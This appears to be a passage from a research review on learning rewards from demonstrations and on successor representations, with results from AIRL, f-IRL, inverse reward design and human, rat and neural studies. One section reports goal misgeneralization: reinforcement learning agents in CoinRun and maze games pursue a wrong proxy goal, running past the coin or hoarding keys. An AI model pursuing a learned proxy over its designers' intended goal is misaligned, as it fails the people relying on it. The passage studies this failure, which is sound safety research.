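$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

In the corridor of three rooms, with a reward of 10 in room Z and $\gamma=0.9$, $g$ should be 10 in Z and 0 elsewhere, while $h$ should equal the rooms' values, which are 8.1 for X, 9 for Y and 10 for Z. Ignoring the bonus for randomness, moving from X to Y then gives $f=0.9\times9-8.1=0$. Staying in X, if that were possible, would give $0.9\times8.1-8.1=-0.81$. All the information about the route is in $h$, so the learner can keep $g$ and discard $h$ when the layout changes. If $g$ may also depend on the action, it could also store the route.

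### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried both versions on small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only actions taken in one state earned a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. The state-action version learned a shaped reward, and its policy under the new probabilities was only slightly better than a random one.

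Fu and colleagues then tested a point that moves through a maze to a goal. During training it had to pass a wall on the left, and afterwards on the right. It reached the goal consistently only with AIRL's state-only reward. The state-action reward encouraged the old path, which was now blocked. They also tested GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that evaluates whole paths instead of single transitions. It scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one, both worse than the −29.9 of an imitator trained with GAIL.

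The harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that it needed a new gait. With the state-only AIRL reward, it learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, but with the state-action reward it failed to move forwards at all.

| What the disabled ant received | Score by the true reward |
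|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| State-only GAN-GCL reward | −43.4 |
| State-action GAN-GCL reward | −44.8 |
| Imitating policy (GAIL) | −58.8 |

Fu and colleagues count this as successful transfer, and the crawling ant did pursue the right goal. But it scored only about two fifths of what was attainable, falling 185 points short, so it would meet the definition of safe transfer used here only if the allowed margin were very generous. GAN-GCL still failed with the state-only restriction, and had trouble learning even the original task.

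Restricting the reward to depend only on state can lower performance in the original environment. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward but 891.9 with a state-only one. The difference was much smaller on three other tasks.

### Does the reward work at home?

A more basic test than transfer is whether a learned reward can train a new policy in the environment it came from. Ni and colleagues argue that rewards from adversarial methods often fail this test because the reward keeps changing with the policy during training. Their method, f-IRL, instead trains a policy on the current reward, compares the states the policy visits with those the expert visits, and raises the reward of paths through states that the expert visits more often than the policy does.

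The f-IRL experiments used four simulated walking and running bodies, with one recorded expert run for each. New policies trained from scratch on the f-IRL rewards earned between 82 and 102 per cent of the expert's return. Policies trained on rewards from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method without a discriminator, did about as well, earning 79 to 96 per cent.

Ni and colleagues' state-only version of AIRL did badly despite extensive tuning. Even before any retraining, it reached 19 per cent of the expert's return on the half-cheetah and at most 1 per cent on the other bodies. Fu and colleagues had reported scores equivalent to 49 per cent on the half-cheetah and 71 per cent on the ant. The two groups trained the policy with different algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, AIRL's results depend heavily on details unrelated to its theory.

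On the disabled ant, the f-IRL reward led to a score of 141.1 and the maximum entropy reward to 145.5. Ni and colleagues list 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, the same figures as Fu and colleagues, so these are probably not new measurements. Their figure for the imitator, −29.9, matches Fu and colleagues' result for the maze, not the ant. The rewards learned by the three algorithms therefore led to between 41 and 46 per cent of the score reached with the true reward. Perhaps recordings of a healthy ant contain too little information about the positions that a crawling ant gets into. On the healthy ant, the f-IRL reward had led to 82 per cent of the expert's return, so much of the shortfall seems to come from the change of body, although the scores for the two ants aren't on the same scale.

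*oIRL* (2020) reports AIRL scores for other altered ants. An ant with legs twice as long scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for one trained on the true reward, and an ant with one shortened leg scored 134.3, compared with 335.4. However, the experimenters moved the trained policy to the new body without retraining it on the learned reward, so these scores reflect how well the old policy works in the new body more than how well the reward transfers.

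*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) directly compares learned rewards with the true one in a maze with a moving point. It uses a distance called EPIC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by shaping and scale. With one choice of transitions for the comparison, the upper estimate of the distance was 0.58 for a state-only AIRL reward and 0.77 for a state-action one. A reward fitted directly to true reward values came within 0.13. With another choice of transitions, the order reversed, to 0.71 for state-only and 0.56 for state-action, so the advantage of the state-only reward depended on which transitions were used.

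Learned rewards also vary in how much shaping they contain. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) reports little shaping in some of its experiments and attributes this to the learning algorithm and environment used.

### A correct training reward and a wrong goal

In all these tests the learner had to guess the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used several video games to show that an agent can also learn the wrong goal while receiving the true reward at every step. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent had learned to go right instead of seeking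 the coin, though it still avoided obstacles competently.

Counting collected coins understates the problem, because an agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent was merely better at avoiding monsters and lava and didn't seek out the coin.

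Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later found coins anywhere. In a maze with a piece of cheese, however, a small amount of variation was not enough. The agent had learned to go to the upper right corner, and when the cheese was placed at random within a region around that corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

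In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

Langosco and colleagues call such failures goal misgeneralization, as opposed to capability failures, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. To distinguish the two, they compare how well the agent's path fits two hypotheses, that it is heading for some goal and that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For a policy that got stuck, the probability was less than 7 per cent.

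### Would separate storage have exposed it?

This comparison shows that an agent acts as if it had a goal, but it doesn't show why. An agent behaves the same way whether it wrongly predicts a coin at the end of the level or values the end wall for its own sake.

Langosco and colleagues' agent had a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic), but no separate models of dynamics and reward. The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Without separate models, the error can't be identified from these estimates, because a high value at the end could reflect either a prediction of a coin there or a reward for the wall.

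Suppose the agent had stored successor features and reward weights, with one feature for touching the coin and another for reaching the wall. In training, both features switch on together and the reward is 10, so any two weights that add up to 10 fit the data perfectly. Weights of 10 and 0 lead the agent to the coin, while weights of 0 and 10 reproduce the observed failure. Separating dynamics from reward would have made this ambiguity easy to detect, since anyone could check that the two features never occurred apart, but it wouldn't have prevented the mistake. If the network had instead learned a single feature for "coin beside wall", nobody could have detected the ambiguity from the weights.

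Separating dynamics from reward would have helped more in another of their games, where the agent collects keys and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The training data in this game distinguish collecting keys from opening chests, because picking up a key earns nothing at that moment. A regression of reward on these two features would give keys a weight of zero, and an agent that planned with this weight and knew how many chests were left would ignore the surplus keys.

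A correct and clearly labelled reward is useful only if it controls what the agent does. When Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the end wall, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly. An agent that computes its actions from stored predictions and weights, or by planning, has no separate actor that could depart from its value estimates.

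### Matching new objects by purpose

Robots that learn from demonstrations can make the same kind of mistake. A person might keep a coffee cup away from a laptop to protect electronics from liquids, but the robot may learn to avoid laptops in general. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by leaving the learned reward unchanged and translating new situations into familiar ones.

The method gives a language model pairs of trajectories, one that the person preferred and one that a standard controller produced, and prompts it to infer the intention that explains the difference. If the person packed a paintbrush, the inferred intention might be "pack art supplies". In a new scene, the language model identifies which objects serve the same intention. It maps modelling clay to the paintbrush, and a toothbrush to a class of irrelevant objects called distractors. The old reward function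 then scores the translated scene.

Amin and colleagues tested this with a robot arm in four simulated tasks, such as packing a backpack and storing valuables in a drawer, using more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often the reward correctly predicted which of two trajectories a person would prefer. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with a language model that didn't know the intention. GIFT did 7 per cent better than the next-best method in the two simpler tasks and 20 per cent better in the two harder ones. GIFT also worked with a real robot arm on two of the tasks.

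These tests changed the objects and their layout but not the dynamics, and comparing pairs of trajectories is a less demanding test of a reward function than optimising a policy. The method also doesn't abstain when the language model is unsure. The robot would probably treat a hazard with no counterpart in training, like outcome C, as an irrelevant distractor. As with the zero weight in the opening example, the reward function returns a definite number for something it has no evidence about.

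### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, keeps that uncertainty. When a designer states reward weights $\tilde w$, the robot doesn't take them literally. It assumes only that they produce good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind, and asks which true weights $w$ would have made them a sensible choice:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

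Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the feature totals that a robot pursuing $\tilde w$ would collect in the training environment, and $P(w)$ is the robot's belief about the true weights before it sees the stated ones. A larger $\beta$ means the robot trusts the designer's skill more. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have stated. A candidate $w$ for the true weights is therefore plausible if the stated weights produce training behavior that scores higher under $w$ than most alternatives would have.

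In the opening example, the designer states weights of 1 for outcome A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Because C can't occur in training, its feature total is zero whatever weights the designer states. The true weight of C therefore cancels out of the formula, and the robot's belief about it doesn't change. For example, a robot that initially thought the weight could be anything from −10 to 10 would still think so.

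The robot then draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the plan with the best worst case. Suppose it is sure about A and B, and knows that action 1 now leads to C 30% of the time. In the worst case, action 1 is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, while action 2 is worth 0.5. The robot correctly chooses action 2, although nobody told it that C is bad. It needs updated predictions to detect the risk.

This kind of caution differs from the risk-aware successor features discussed earlier, which respond to variance in outcomes. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of inverse reward design as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. If action 1 always led to C, the outcome would have no variance, but the robot would still be uncertain about C's worth.

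#### The choice of a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every feature total doesn't affect ordinary planning but can change the result of worst-case planning. For example, if the robot measures both actions relative to action 1, action 1 scores 0. Action 2 scores 0.5 − 0.7 − 0.3$w_C$, where $w_C$ is the weight of C. Its worst case is −3.2, when $w_C$ is 10, so the same cautious rule now recommends action 1.

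The researchers tried several reference points, and the average feature totals from training worked best. In the example, this means comparing both actions with a certain A. Action 1 then scores −3.3 in the worst case and action 2 scores −0.5, so the robot again chooses action 2. The researchers suspect that the best reference point depends on the situation, and that this one worked because their test maps resembled the training map.

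#### Lava without a label

The experiments tested the method in Lavaland, where the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. In the easy version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, so lava received an arbitrary score.

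Robots that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted entered the lava less often than robots that optimized it as written, even when no feature identified lava. The method did less well when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into the three familiar types and based the reward on its output. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which removed the information the robot needed to recognize the square as unfamiliar.

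In another test, which resembled CoinRun, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The training data couldn't show which sensor the reward should depend on, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

#### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning also avoids good things the designer didn't mention, such as "a giant pot of gold". If C were worth 10, action 1 would be worth 3.7 on average, and the cautious robot would forgo 3.2 by taking action 2. The robot can be too careful even when C is worth −5. It avoids action 1 once C's probability exceeds 1/22, although action 1 is better until that probability reaches 1/12. Between those two probabilities, the robot loses up to 0.23.

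How much this caution restricts the robot depends on how bad it thinks an unseen outcome could be. With a lower limit of −100, it would avoid action 1 if C occurred more than about once in 200 tries. In a world full of unfamiliar things, such a robot would hardly move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect the robot will have to ask the designer about the features it is unsure of. Their method also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, and it is limited to small environments because it has to solve many planning problems.

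### Choosing among all rewards that fit

A learner can be careful without assigning probabilities to rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the set $\mathcal R$ of all rewards that fit the available demonstrations and comparisons. Most methods pick one reward from this set more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the decision $x$ whose loss is smallest under the least favourable reward in the set:

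$$\min_x\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x)$$

For planning under new dynamics, $L(r,x)$ is the suboptimality of policy $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. Minimizing the worst-case loss differs from maximizing the worst-case reward, because a policy also incurs a loss when it misses a large reward it could have obtained.

In the example, suppose again that C could be worth from −10 to 10. Action 1 loses 2.8 relative to action 2 if C is worth −10, and action 2 loses 3.2 relative to action 1 if C is worth 10. The best policy by this rule is to choose at random, taking action 1 with probability 8/15, so that the expected loss is at most 1.49 either way.

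| Rule | Average true reward if C is worth −5 | If C is worth 0 | If C is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the zero weight literally | −0.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | −0.19 | 0.61 | 2.21 |

Minimising the worst-case loss is less cautious but protects less well against disaster. If the learner could rule out C being better than A, it would take action 1 only about 15 per cent of the time. Both cautious rules therefore depend on limits that somebody has to set without evidence from training.

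If the smallest worst-case loss is too large, no decision is safe on the available evidence, and the learner needs more feedback. One way to get it is to choose where to watch the demonstrator, as described earlier.

So far, Lazzati and Metelli have a practical algorithm only for the simpler problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the highest and lowest differences allowed by any reward that fits the feedback, and reports the midpoint. In their demonstration, an agent drives along a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it, each with an unknown value to a simulated person. After six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, the difference between two policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint of 0.2 could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary fitting reward could be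 wrong by up to 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the error was 0.19. Because the range includes zero, however, the feedback didn't establish which policy the person would prefer.

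## How people and rodents adapt to changed rewards and changed routes

Psychologists can't observe the predictions an animal has stored, but they can change how much an outcome is worth or the route to it, then watch what the animal does on its first attempt afterwards. For example, they can make a food less appealing or block the usual path to it. Different ways of storing knowledge lead to different first attempts, so these experiments can test whether living subjects use a successor representation.

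### The signature of stored predictions

Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to test people in 2017. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the three phases of their task. In the learning phase, participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. In the relearning phase, the sequences began at the second stimulus and something had changed. In the decision phase, participants said which starting stimulus they preferred. They had not seen either starting stimulus since the change, so they had to work out its new value from what they had learned about the later parts of the sequences.

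Suppose the sequence car, tree, boat earns 10 points and the sequence lamp, shoe, kite earns 1 point. In *reward revaluation*, the sequences stay the same but the rewards swap, so the boat now earns 1 and the kite 10. In *transition revaluation*, the boat still earns 10 and the kite 1, but the tree now leads to the kite and the shoe to the boat. Either way, the tree now leads to 1 point and the shoe to 10, so participants should switch their preference from the car to the lamp.

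With a discount factor of 0.9, three kinds of learner would value the car and the lamp as follows:

| What the learner stores | Car and lamp after the rewards swap | Car and lamp after the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| Successor representation and rewards | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| One-step transitions and rewards | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 |

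The successor learner's row for the car still predicts the boat, because only a sequence that starts with the car can correct that row. The learner therefore chooses wrongly after a change in route, though it chooses correctly after a change in reward. Russek and colleagues stress that such failures are categorical. In their simulations, an algorithm whose stored quantities could not produce the right choice failed the test at every setting of the learning rate and other parameters.

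Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, but still adapted to changed routes more often than random changes of mind would explain. No single row of the table predicts this pattern, so the researchers favoured a mixture in which people rely largely on stored predictions but also either do some planning or update those predictions offline between phases.

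A planner that learns new rewards quickly and new transitions slowly would also do better when the rewards change than when the transitions change, without storing any long-run predictions. To rule out this explanation, Momennejad and colleagues proposed a further test in which only a reward changes but the successor learner should still fail.

### When a new reward defeats old predictions

In this test, called *policy revaluation*, successor predictions can fail because they are based on the agent's earlier behavior. Suppose a left corridor leads to two rooms worth 5 and 0, and a right corridor leads to two rooms worth 3 and 0. An agent learns to enter the better room in each corridor, and from the entrance it goes left. Somebody then puts a reward of 10 in the empty room on the right and places the agent there to collect it. The agent now knows the room's value, but it still uses its stored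 prediction that the right corridor leads to the room worth 3. Ignoring discounting, it values left at 5 and right at 3, so it goes left and misses the 10.

Russek and colleagues simulated a maze version of this problem. Their agent learned to reach one reward from two starting points, then discovered a larger reward in a corner off its usual routes. It still headed for the smaller reward when it started from one of the two points.

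Recomputing the predictions from an up-to-date table of transitions didn't help. An agent that did this passed the earlier detour test, but it used its past choices to predict where it would go, and it had never chosen to enter that corner. A full planner doesn't have this problem.

The researchers also simulated an agent that rehearses remembered transitions between decisions. For each remembered step, the agent updates its predictions as if it would next take the action that now looks best. After 10,000 rehearsed steps, it passed all three tests. With too few steps, it still adapted to an ordinary change in reward but failed when the route or the best policy changed. By contrast, an agent that rehearsed to update stored values failed all three tests when it had too little time.

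An experiment could test whether people rehearse in this way. If they do, a shorter rest or a distracting task before the decision should impair their response to changed routes more than their response to changed rewards.

### Five kinds of change in a virtual apartment

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered online study of 520 people that included policy revaluation. Participants moved through an environment of ten states in five stages, looking for cash in a virtual apartment or for glasses of their favourite alcoholic drink in a virtual bar. Half had a high-risk drinking pattern, so the researchers could test whether such people rely more on stored predictions.

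Each participant went through five conditions, each with its own environment. In each condition, they first made 24 trips from the starting state, four of which followed prescribed paths so that everyone saw every path once. They then made nine trips that began at the third stage, where they discovered the change. Finally, they made five choices from the start without learning whether they were right. The analysis included only people who had learned the best path in every condition before the change.

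In a control condition, a new reward appeared without changing the best path, which showed how often people switched by mistake. The table compares the other four conditions, where the best path did change. Each number is an odds ratio, the odds of switching to a different path after a new reward divided by the odds of switching after a change in route.

| Where the new reward appeared | All participants | Apartment | Bar |
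|---|---|---|---|
| In place of a small reward | 25.0 | 73.1 | 8.6 |
| On the way to a small reward | 24.0 | 81.8 | 7.0 |
| Off the usual paths (policy revaluation) | 19.6 | 67.5 | 5.7 |

An odds ratio of 25 means that someone with a 10 per cent chance of switching after a route change has about a 74 per cent chance after a reward change. This higher rate of switching after reward changes confirms the 2017 result. Participants overall also switched more often after route changes than in the control condition. But the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment did not, so they showed no sign of the partial planning that the 2017 study had found.

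The results in the bottom row contradict the standard successor representation. People adapted about as well to a large reward off their usual paths as to one that replaced a small reward, with no statistically significant difference. Simulated successor learners also often failed to find the best path initially, whereas only 4 to 6 per cent of people failed in each condition.

#### Slow planners or broader predictions

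A planner that learns transitions slowly would produce this pattern. So would a successor representation that assumes random choices at every fork instead of the person's own habits. In the example with two corridors, random choices make the left corridor worth 2.5 and the right one 1.5 before the change. When the reward of 10 appears, the right corridor's value rises to 6.5, so the agent goes right. The agent still fails when the routes change, because its predictions depend on the old connections.

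Such predictions are flexible and take little compute, but they undervalue places that offer one excellent option among poor ones. If both rooms on the right had been worth 3 from the start, the agent would have valued the right corridor at 3 and the left at 2.5, so it would have missed the room worth 5.

Musial and colleagues consider random-policy predictions, combined with some reliance on stored values, a more likely explanation than a slow planner. The best model of this kind fitted the choices slightly better than the best model with a slow planner. People also chose faster after a change in route than after a change in reward (about 552 against 599 milliseconds), although a planner would have to work through the paths in both cases. But the researchers thought of random-policy predictions only after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that the slow planner remains possible. They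 suggest giving people more relearning trials to decide between the two. A slow planner would then get better at adapting to new routes, while a successor learner would not, because it would still never travel from the start.

Both high-risk and low-risk drinkers adapted less well to new rewards in the bar, where the fitted models gave more weight to stored values. People had learned the original paths equally well in both settings, so lower motivation in the bar is an unlikely explanation. How people combine stored values and predictions may therefore change between places even when the task's structure stays the same. High-risk drinkers did not rely more on stored predictions than low-risk drinkers did.

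### What rats learn without a reward

Much older experiments provide evidence that animals learn about their surroundings without being rewarded. In the latent learning studies of Blodgett and Tolman, rats explored a maze with no food in it and showed no clear progress towards the goal box. When food appeared there between 3 and 11 days later, they quickly outperformed rats that had not explored the maze. A learner that stores only values would have learned little from the days without food. But a planner and a successor learner would both have learned the layout, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

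*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reviews later experiments that varied what the animals did during exploration. In one, Karn and Munn removed some rats from the maze when the rats reached the place where food would later appear, and removed others after the same amount of time, wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, but those removed at the future food site learned fastest.

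Sutherland and Linggard found something similar with rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats previously exposed to the correct platform location learned it rapidly. Rats exposed to a wrong location initially took longer than rats new to the pool, but overtook them after learning the correct one. Their knowledge of the pool helped them, but they also tended to go to the wrong place.

Successor predictions would explain this, since they reflect where the animal has tended to end up. Menezes and colleagues simulated the experiments with an agent that learned successor features through a neural network. The agent explored a 10 × 10 grid or a copy of Tolman's maze for 50 trials without reward, then ran 50 more with a reward at the goal. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped most, as it had with the rats. The type of exploration made no difference for another agent, which used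 remembered experience to train action values.

However, the simulation depends on an unusual assumption. To represent the time rats spent confined in the goal box, the researchers made the agent repeatedly rehearse a transition from the goal to itself. This rehearsal raised the predicted number of visits to the goal from everywhere in the maze, and agents without it failed to learn the task. The comparison agent also failed to build a usable model of the maze during exploration, so the results don't show how a competent planner would behave.

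Physical restrictions on exploration mattered too. In an experiment by Daub, exploring beforehand helped rats in a maze without doors. But when one-way doors kept rats from retracing their steps during the rewarded phase, rats new to the maze did almost as well as rats that had explored it. The simulated successor agent also learned faster with one-way doors. It benefited even when the doors were present only during exploration, a case Daub did not test.

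### Detours and shortcuts

Tolman and Honzik's detour task tests more directly what happens when the dynamics change. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes a version for simulated animals, with three paths of increasing length to the food. On the first day all the paths were open, and the animals came to prefer the shortest. For the next 13 days a block closed the shortest path. On day 15 the block was on a stretch shared by the shortest and middle paths, so only the longest path was open.

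An animal that runs into this block and returns to the start has seen only that the short path is closed. A planner with a map would infer that the middle path is closed too and take the longest one. A successor learner would try the middle path next, because its predictions for that path are still the old ones. Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats tended to choose the longest path, which favours the planner.

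Rats don't always adapt well to a changed route. In Tolman's sunburst maze, the experimenters replaced a roundabout corridor that rats had used to reach food with a set of arms pointing in different directions. According to *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, 19 of 56 rats eventually chose the arm that pointed straight at the food, so about two thirds did not find the shortcut. Other researchers have criticised the method and had difficulty reproducing the result.

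### Rats, people and algorithms in 25 mazes

A single detour gives each animal only one chance to show its strategy. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) collected far more evidence by testing nine rats, 18 people and three kinds of simulated agent on the same 25 maze layouts. The maze was a square of 100 removable sections with a hidden goal that never moved. Rats walked through a real maze for chocolate milk, while people wore a virtual reality headset and looked for a gold star worth money. After training on the complete square, rats and people had ten trials on each layout, starting from different points, and 45 seconds per trial to reach the goal.

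People and rodents both adapted within a few trials and sometimes found a nearly optimal path on the first trial. People generally reached the goal more often and by shorter routes, but both spent their time in similar parts of the maze.

The researchers then calculated how well each algorithm predicted every step. An agent with a successor representation gave the best prediction on 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. A planner with a learned map came second, and an agent with stored action values came last. When the agents moved through the mazes themselves, the planner reached the goal most often. It also did better than the people and the rats on the first five trials of a new layout. The successor agent's predictions were therefore best partly because it made mistakes similar to those of the people and rats. It initially followed its old predictions into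 dead ends, and learned to avoid them after a few trials.

People seemed to plan when a layout was new. Their paths were closer to the planner's on the first five trials and to the successor agent's on the last five. de Cothi and colleagues suggest that people switch to stored predictions, which take less computation, once these work well enough. But the later trials also started from places that needed longer and more complicated routes, so people may have planned less because planning had become harder.

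In all these trials, rats and people could correct their predictions by walking through the altered maze. People can't do this in the relearning phase of the car and lamp task, because it never starts from the beginning of a sequence. The maze results therefore show how quickly outdated predictions improve with experience, while the revaluation tasks show how far people can correct them by inference alone.

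### How experience corrects a prediction

How quickly such experience helps depends on the learning rule. Suppose a corridor used to lead from room X through room Y to room Z, but the door in Y now opens into a new room, W. One rule, *bootstrapping*, updates the prediction for each room from the stored prediction for the next. On the first walk, the agent updates X using Y's old prediction, that Z comes next, and only then learns that Y leads to W. On the second walk, it updates X's prediction to include W. A longer corridor would require more walks.

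An agent with *eligibility traces* keeps a fading record of the rooms it has just left. When it enters W, it updates its predictions for both Y and X, so one walk begins to correct the whole route.

*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) looked for both rules in people's reaction times. Participants responded to 1,500 cues by pressing one or two keys as quickly as possible. They didn't know that the cues followed a random walk through a network of 15 points. People respond faster to what they expect, so each reaction time indicates how strongly they expected that cue. The analysis covered three types of network, with 173 to 185 people for each.

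To the researchers' surprise, the best single predictor of reaction times was how often a cue had appeared recently, regardless of what preceded it. Adding successor predictions improved the fit more than adding predictions of only the next cue. People therefore seem to learn long-run predictions alongside a much cruder expectation that recent events will recur. The estimated discount factors, between 0.717 and 0.894, imply that the predictions extended about 3.5 to 9.4 steps ahead.

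The trace parameter in Kahn and colleagues' model runs from 0, for pure bootstrapping, to 1, for learning almost entirely through traces. Estimates for the three networks ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. They also compared sequences that ended in the same three cues but differed in whether a trace could already have linked the last two. People were about 30 milliseconds faster when it could. A similar test for bootstrapping found no significant effect, but it had far fewer observations and could have missed an effect of the same size.

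If people use the same learning rule when choosing routes, one trip along a changed route would substantially update their predictions for its earlier stages. Participants made no such choices in this experiment, so whether these predictions also guide decisions is still unknown. Traces would not help in the relearning phase of the revaluation tasks, because they update predictions only for places the learner has recently visited.

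### Reusing an old policy for a new goal

People may also handle a new goal by reusing a whole policy from an earlier task, as generalized policy improvement does. An invented example shows how an experimenter could distinguish this from planning. A left door leads to a choice of 20 pieces of wood, 20 pieces of stone, or 12 of each, and a right door leads to 11 of each. Someone who has practised collecting only wood, and then only stone, has learned to go left and take 20 pieces for each task.

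Now wood and stone become equally valuable. A planner goes left and takes 12 of each, for a total of 24. Someone who evaluates only the old policies expects 20 from the left door, because neither policy took the mixed pile. They expect 22 from the right door, so they go right. This earns more than repeating either old policy would, but less than the best available choice.

Tomov and colleagues (2021) tested people on a two-step task with several features and changing rewards. People who learned the task tended to solve new versions by reusing solutions from earlier ones, consistent with successor features and generalized policy improvement. The versions differed only in reward, so the study supports reuse in the setting the method was designed for. It doesn't show whether people notice when a change in the environment has made an old policy worse than it looks.

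### Subjects who know what outcomes are worth

In all the experiments that involve rewards, subjects learn directly what the outcomes are worth. Participants in the virtual apartment saw the amount of cash, and the rats in the changing maze tasted the chocolate milk. A wrong turn after the layout changed could therefore result from outdated predictions or poor planning, but hardly from a mistaken belief about the reward's worth. These experiments provide almost no evidence about a learner that has inferred the wrong reward.

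A modified apartment task could separate mistakes about another person's goal from mistakes about the layout. During learning, every drawer with cash in it would also be blue, and participants would have to infer from another person's choices whether that person wanted cash or blue drawers. The experimenters would then change the routes so that participants came across blue drawers without cash and cash in drawers that weren't blue. They could ask participants to choose on the other person's behalf, and test separately whether the participants had learned the new routes.

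Researchers face a similar inference problem when they interpret an animal's behaviour. The maze study used algorithms that treat shorter routes as better, but de Cothi and colleagues point out that rats also avoid predators and look for safe places to groom. Their rats spent more time along the edge of the maze than people did. Suppose a rat can reach its goal by crossing eight open squares or eleven edge squares, and it finds each open square as unpleasant as 1.5 edge squares. The open route is then as unpleasant as 12 edge squares, so a rat that plans perfectly takes the longer route along the edge. A researcher who assumes that the rat wants the shortest route would conclude that it had planned badly.

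## What brain recordings show about successor representations

Behaviour alone hasn't settled whether people and rodents store long-run predictions, because a slow planner can make the same mistakes as a successor learner. Brain recordings provide a second kind of evidence, mostly from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in one area, called the cell's place field.

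### Place cells as predictions

In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed that a place cell signals where the animal is likely to be soon. The traditional view is that it signals where the animal is now. In their model, each cell stands for one location and fires in proportion to the expected discounted number of future visits to it. The activity of all the cells at one moment is then a row of the successor matrix, and the place field of a single cell is a column.

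In the corridor of rooms X, Y and Z, with a discount factor of 0.9, the cell for room Z fires at a relative rate of 0.81 in X, 0.9 in Y and 1 in Z. If the corridor continued and the animal never turned back, the cell would not fire beyond Z. Its firing field therefore stretches backwards, against the direction of travel. Experimenters had already seen this skew in animals that ran repeatedly in one direction along a track. An animal that wanders an open room in all directions should have roughly round fields, and recordings show this too.

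The model also accounts for fields that bend around barriers. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall may be close together, but an animal at one won't soon reach the other, so a cell tends to fire on only one side. When experimenters blocked a path in a detour maze, fields near the barrier changed more than distant ones.

In the model, rewards affect the predicted place fields only by gradually changing the animal's routes. In a ring-shaped pool with a hidden platform, more place fields were centred on the platform's segment than on any other, and the segment just before it had the second most. The model reproduces this order, but it also implies larger fields near the platform, whereas the recorded fields were about the same size everywhere.

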